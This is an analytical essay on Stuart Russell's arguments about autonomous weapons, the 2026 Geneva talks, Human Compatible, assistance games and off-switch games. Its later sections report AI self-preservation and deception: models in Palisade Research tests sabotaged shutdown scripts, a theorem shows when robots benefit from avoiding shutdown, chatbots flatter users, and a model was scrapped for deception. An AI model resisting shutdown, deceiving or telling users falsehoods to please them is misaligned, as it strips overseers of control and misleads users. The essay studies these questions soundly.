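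The two sides disagreed less about terrorists than their tone implied. Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but he also wrote that the technology for crude homemade versions was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell agreed that a ban would not stop terrorists from getting small numbers of weapons, but the two disagreed about whether they could get large numbers. In his rejoinder, Scharre (2018) pointed to 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but not large enough to justify talk of mass destruction.

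That prediction has held up so far. *Moving Targets*, a study of what the war in Ukraine means for terrorism, describes cheap drones as a rapidly growing threat, but mainly as a means for small groups to carry out precision attacks. Terrorists also have simpler options. One commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, an online essay, argued that a rifle or a truck driven into a crowd kills more people with less effort than drones at $500 each. States, or groups they supply, are therefore more likely to use a very large swarm. The film does not identify its attackers, and Russell's argument does not depend on their being terrorists.

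### Where autonomy begins, and whether anyone could check

Another objection to a ban is that nobody can define what it would cover. CNAS (2015) reported that governments and campaigners at that year's UN meeting held "frequently incompatible" notions of autonomy. Some thought existing weapons qualified, while Britain argued that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist.

Russell thinks the concept of an autonomous weapon is simple. People write a chess program and start it, but the program chooses the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. A weapon is autonomous in the same sense if it chooses its targets based on what its sensors detect after launch. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he added that arguing over definitions is a way of putting off the decision about what to do.

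The drones in Ukraine are a harder case than chess. Choussat (2026) wrote in July that drone strikes now cause most of the casualties on both sides, but that people still pilot most of the small attack drones and leave only the final approach to AI. These are not lethal autonomous weapons, because the pilot has already chosen the target. However, *Drones* also describes a Ukrainian system that recognises seven kinds of target, including infantry, and can choose which of several to strike. That system is a lethal autonomous weapon if no person confirms its choice, but an outsider watching the attack could not tell whether someone had.

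Russell's best-known real case has the same weakness. He cites a 2021 UN report on Libya as evidence that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, autonomously hunted retreating fighters in 2020. But the words he quotes from the report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", could equally describe a piloted attack. The manufacturer did market the Kargu as able to recognise and attack people on its own, though whether it did so in Libya remains uncertain.

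AI that helps officers select targets is a separate category, because a person still orders the strike. FLI does not always distinguish between the categories. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) cited "accidental school strikes" as a reason for a treaty without saying whether an autonomous weapon had carried out any of them. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would not prevent a commander from approving a bad target suggested by software.

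The same difficulty makes a ban hard to verify, which is, if anything, a worse problem. Russell's chemical model depends on keeping large quantities off the market, but large quantities of cheap armed drones are already sold legally as piloted weapons. One Ukrainian supplier sells an "autonomy module" for $50 to $100. Inspectors can count tons of a precursor chemical far more easily than they can prove that a million drones lack a piece of software. Russell's proposed duties on manufacturers would still help against a new factory for palm-sized drones, which have few other military uses, but they would do much less about a country that already has millions of larger ones.

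### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate a binding agreement. They had a chance to begin at the CCW's review conference, which started in Geneva on 16 November.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the talks. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by about 3:30 both were gone. The states agreed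 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the conference of the convention's 128 member states produced no mandate to negotiate a ban.

Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another forum. His statement, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), also asserts that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". This uses the word much more broadly than the film does, since people still pilot most of the small drones that kill in Ukraine. Russell had written in 2022 that the diplomacy would "inevitably" shift to the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block progress.

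### Russell's two forecasts

In the *Bulletin* interview of December 2017, Russell guessed that a wartime crash project like the Manhattan Project could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. No government is known to have tried, so the guess remains untested. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years already looks far too long, since cheap drones were recognising and homing in on targets by 2024. But after more than four years of full-scale war, neither side has managed to do without pilots for most small drones, despite every incentive to do so. According to Choussat, this is because software still struggles to tell friend from enemy among camouflage and decoys. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would not face that problem, so Russell's estimate may be more accurate for that use than for combat.

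Russell also put the odds of a ban within a decade at "less than 50/50". That cautious forecast looks right, because the decade ends in December 2027 and, after Geneva, a ban by then would need another forum to move remarkably fast. When Crowder asked which country was most likely to obstruct the talks, Russell named Russia.

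## Human Compatible and its connection with the institute's campaigns

Several of the main ideas in *Human Compatible* (2019) are older than FLI's grants. Russell had already proposed "provably beneficial" AI in his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, with an asterisk after each word and the question "Yes, but how?" underneath. He considered sealing a machine off from the world, restricting it to answering questions, and using one superintelligent system to check the design of another. He also suggested that a machine could learn what people want by starting from a broad prior, which gives some probability to many different accounts of human preferences, and narrowing them down as evidence came in. A cautious machine would then avoid drastic actions, to allow for the chance that it might be wrong about what people value.

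According to the slides, a narrow guess is dangerous because if a designer leaves something out of a machine's objective, the best way to achieve the objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. A car programmed only to minimise journey time, for example, could drive in ways that injure its passengers. The slides also mention "cooperative IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning), in which person and machine are players in a single game. Russell gave a public lecture under the same title in Cambridge. Its abstract, reproduced in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), argued that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". *Human Compatible* describes what the field should turn away from and what it should do instead.

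### The standard model and the three principles

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He told the Carnegie Council in early 2020 that this is poor engineering because "the more we succeed at it the worse it gets". A chess program never tries to bribe the referee, but only because it isn't intelligent enough to think of it. Russell compares the designer to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) applies the comparison to careless prompts given to advanced AI.

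Russell also gave a real example. People use about 20,000 categories for the objects they see, so a program that labels photographs can make roughly 400 million different kinds of mistake. Developers trained such programs as if every mistake were equally bad. Then Google's software labelled a person as a gorilla, which was far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Nobody has written down how bad each of the 400 million mistakes would be, so Russell wanted the program to treat this as unknown, and to ask a person or decline to answer when a mistake might be serious.

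*Human Compatible* generalises this into three principles:

- "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
- "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are."
- "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

Russell wrote the principles in *Human Compatible* to guide designers, not as rules to program into a machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine must give at least a tiny probability to every logically possible preference, because if it rules one out at the start, it can never learn from evidence that a person holds it.

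### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, set out the mathematics three years before *Human Compatible* was published. It defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, represented by θ. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and providing it, without copying the human's desires. For example, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should bring her coffee, not want some itself.

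In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell uses an example about office supplies to show that a human has a reason to teach a robot her preferences. Suppose a staple is worth 51 cents to her and a paperclip 49 cents. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the item she likes best, the robot learns that she prefers staples but not by how little, so it makes 90 more and the total is worth $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Earlier methods assumed that people simply perform a task as well as they can, so they would have missed this incentive to teach.

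The acknowledgements of the 2016 paper list FLI as a funder, along with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and Russell's centre at Berkeley. A companion paper on switching machines off also lists FLI as a funder. Neither paper gives the amount each funder contributed. "Cooperative IRL" was already in the Puerto Rico slides, so FLI's money helped Russell's group develop an existing idea.

### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

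Russell's best-known application of the assistance game concerns shutdown. In the book's example, a robot is considering whether to reserve an expensive hotel for its owner. It does not know how much she would like this, and treats every value between -40 and +60 as equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0.

If the robot books at once, the average value is 10, halfway between -40 and +60. If it proposes the booking and lets her decide, she blocks it whenever the value is negative. The value has a 60% chance of being positive and averages 30 when it is, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings she prevents. A robot that wants the best for her therefore has a reason to preserve her ability to stop it.

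*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved in general that if the owner decides rationally and the robot is unsure whether an action would be good or bad for her, deferring to her is strictly better than acting at once or shutting itself down. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, because it would learn nothing from her decision.

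The book's example assumes that the owner never misjudges, but it can be extended to one who does. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whatever the stakes. She then loses a fraction p of the 18 points from good bookings and incurs a fraction p of the 8-point loss from bad ones. Deferring is now worth 18(1 - p) - 8p, or 18 - 26p. Acting at once is worth 10 points, so deferring is better only while p is below 8/26, about 0.31, and a robot whose owner is wrong a third of the time would act without deferring to her.

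A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where the child should not have an off switch. The problem is that the robot decides which people are not competent to switch it off.

### Does the deference last?

The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose that after years of booking hotels it has narrowed the range to between -5 and +25. The average is still 10, but deferring to a perfect judge is now worth only about 10.4, so the robot no longer gains by consulting an owner who is wrong more than about 4% of the time. This does little harm if the robot has learned its owner's preferences correctly, since it will rarely book a hotel she dislikes, but if it has learned them incorrectly, it will ignore her when she most needs to stop it.

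Russell's answer is the broad prior, which is meant to keep the truth among the possibilities. It's a good principle, but no real computer can track every possible preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants serves its owner worse, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They acknowledged that their robot could learn about the owner's wishes only through the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality.

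*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, raises a more serious problem. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Without that assumption, the robot sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, because she may be about to stop something good for reasons the robot can see are mistaken. A machine more capable than people would nearly always know things they don't. In 2020 Russell told the Carnegie Council that he had "not heard any pushback that holds together", but his later paper is a counterexample to at least the simple version of the argument.

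### Whose preferences?

The 2016 game has one human, whose preferences never change. Real machines serve many people who want incompatible things, a problem Russell discusses in his 2019 slides for FLI. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if everyone has the same expectations about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without hurting another amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their preferences. But people's expectations differ, and Russell and two colleagues found in 2018 that the weights should then shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. In effect, people bet influence on their own beliefs. The result leaves open what the starting weights should be, which is the question people disagree about.

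Preferences that change are harder still to handle. In Russell's example, a machine that understood people might refuse to tie a child's shoelaces so that the child learned to do it, even though the child will always ask for help. He worried that shortsighted people would design this restraint out of their machines. He did not say how a machine should choose between what people want now and what they would want if they became more capable, and the first principle doesn't settle it.

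### Language models and the problem of scale

Assistance games were also very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made computing exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster. It described even a small game, in which a robot helps cook a meal without knowing which one, as previously "intractable". The largest advance came in 2025, when Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, published AssistanceZero. Their assistant helps a person build structures in the video game *Minecraft*, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. It did better than assistants trained by imitation, and people who used it needed fewer actions to finish. This weakens the objection that assistance games work only in toy problems, though *Minecraft* is still much simpler than an office.

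However, no leading chatbot works this way. Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, which returns to the standard model with approval as the fixed objective. Russell himself criticized this in November 2026, warning that chatbots learn to please users and may tell them what they want to hear even when it is false.

A deeper objection is that his diagnosis may not fit these systems. The AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout reviewed *Human Compatible* enthusiastically but later added a warning that it is a misconception to treat reward as the machine's goal, because in many cases reward only adjusts the system during training. If he is right, a developer could reward a model for deferring to people and still not get one that aims to defer. Russell's theorems describe what designers should want from a machine, but not how to get it from a neural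 network whose aims nobody can read.

### Would a machine resist at all?

Some critics think the problem is imaginary. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, argued in 2015 that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone built in an instinct for self-preservation. Russell's reply appears on a slide from his workshop talk at Asilomar, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, a machine has a reason to resist shutdown if it would leave its task unfinished. The research-priorities document makes the same point.

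Later experiments partly support Russell's view. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown script, in some versions of the test up to 97% of the time, though nobody had programmed them to preserve themselves. But when two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, ran a similar test and clearly told models that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared. This looks more like an excessive drive to finish the task than an instinct for self-preservation. It still counts against LeCun's claim, since that drive was enough to make models resist shutdown, but it also suggests that clear instructions solve the problem in easy cases.

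Two reviewers of the book, David Leslie in *Nature* and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *The New York Times*, made a different objection. They doubted that a truly intelligent machine could do something as stupid as suffocating humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Mitchell thought general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgement. Language models now have a good deal of both, and developers still can't rely on them to behave, so a system evidently can understand what people want without acting on it. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time".

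### Misuse and loss of control

*Human Compatible* discusses autonomous weapons as a misuse of AI, separately from its main argument about loss of control. The Puerto Rico slides had already made this distinction. They described misuse as a case where a machine's goals match those of "a nefarious subgroup", a danger that AI shares with nuclear fission and synthetic biology. A drone that kills the people its owner wants dead works as its owner intends, whereas in a loss of control the machine does something that nobody wants, including its owner.

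Russell told the Carnegie Council that he would like to treat autonomous weapons "as a separate concern" from the control problem, because the weapons would not be too clever. The danger he described was that people would make billions of them and kill one another. He saw one link between the problems, since a highly capable AI without a body could take over existing fleets of weapons. That is a reason to have fewer such weapons, but a weapons treaty would not solve the control problem.

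The three principles in *Human Compatible* would not stop autonomous weapons. Faithfully serving a warlord's preferences would make a robot a better weapon. Only a machine that gave weight to everybody's preferences would refuse to be used this way, and no army would buy one. Russell therefore needed his campaign for a ban as well as his research programme.

FLI has emphasized the connection more. In its *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), the host, Lucas Perry, asked how the world could deal with advanced AI if it could not even agree that machines should not decide to kill. On this view, a weapons treaty is practice for governing advanced AI. Scharre, a critic of *Slaughterbots*, partly agreed. He thought that a first agreement would build "institutional muscle memory" and personal ties, even if its rules did not matter much, and noted that the campaign against killer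 robots had grown out of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. But he called the stakes of autonomous weapons "certainly not existential".

The rehearsal argument is reasonable up to a point. Diplomats who have worked out how to define and inspect one kind of AI would probably be quicker with the next. But a weapons ban works if governments choose to obey it, because obeying requires no new technical knowledge. A government that sincerely wanted to keep control of a superintelligent machine would still not know how, and a treaty could only allow time for somebody to find out. The incentives also differ. An army can gain from an autonomous weapon, while no state gains from losing control of its AI, so failure in Geneva does not prove that an agreement on advanced AI is impossible. Still, if the weapons talks were a rehearsal, their result in November 2026 was not encouraging.

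### From research to licences

In his slides for colleagues in Puerto Rico, Russell wrote that "The goal is not to stop AI research" and qualified his mention of a global regulatory framework with "if it's needed". But he also cited a precedent for legal limits. Biologists had restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA in 1975, and the US drug regulator later enforced a ban on altering the human germline.

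Russell signed FLI's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 he backed FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but it shows that he wanted developers to prove safety first. This position is harder to reconcile with the argument in *Human Compatible* that economic pressure makes continued progress in AI inevitable.

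By October 2026 Russell was more specific. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview with The Information, reports that he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify models before release, as they certify passenger aircraft. He also regretted having introduced the term "value alignment", because it leads people to think that the only answer is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. This view fits the assistance game, where the robot can be useful while still unsure what people want, but it fits less well with the hope, at the end of the 2016 paper, for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose".

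His interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR the following month, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), mixed the two kinds of danger. He warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year be powerful enough for users to misuse them by removing the safeguards and making biological weapons. He suggested that manufacturers build a permanent lock into computer chips. Like his plan for drones, this would make manufacturers responsible, because nobody can recall software once it has spread.

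To prevent loss of control, he again recommended machines that are unsure of their goals, and added that when information is lacking they should put humanity's interests before those of the individual user. But he also called for a universal shutdown mechanism, with a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The robot in *Human Compatible* doesn't need such a code because it already has reasons to let people switch it off. Russell still supports that design, but he now also wants protection against machines built without it, including every leading model on the market. He has moved towards legal limits mostly because the companies did not adopt his research programme. A licensing authority could require the evidence of safety that he had once hoped engineers would provide voluntarily.
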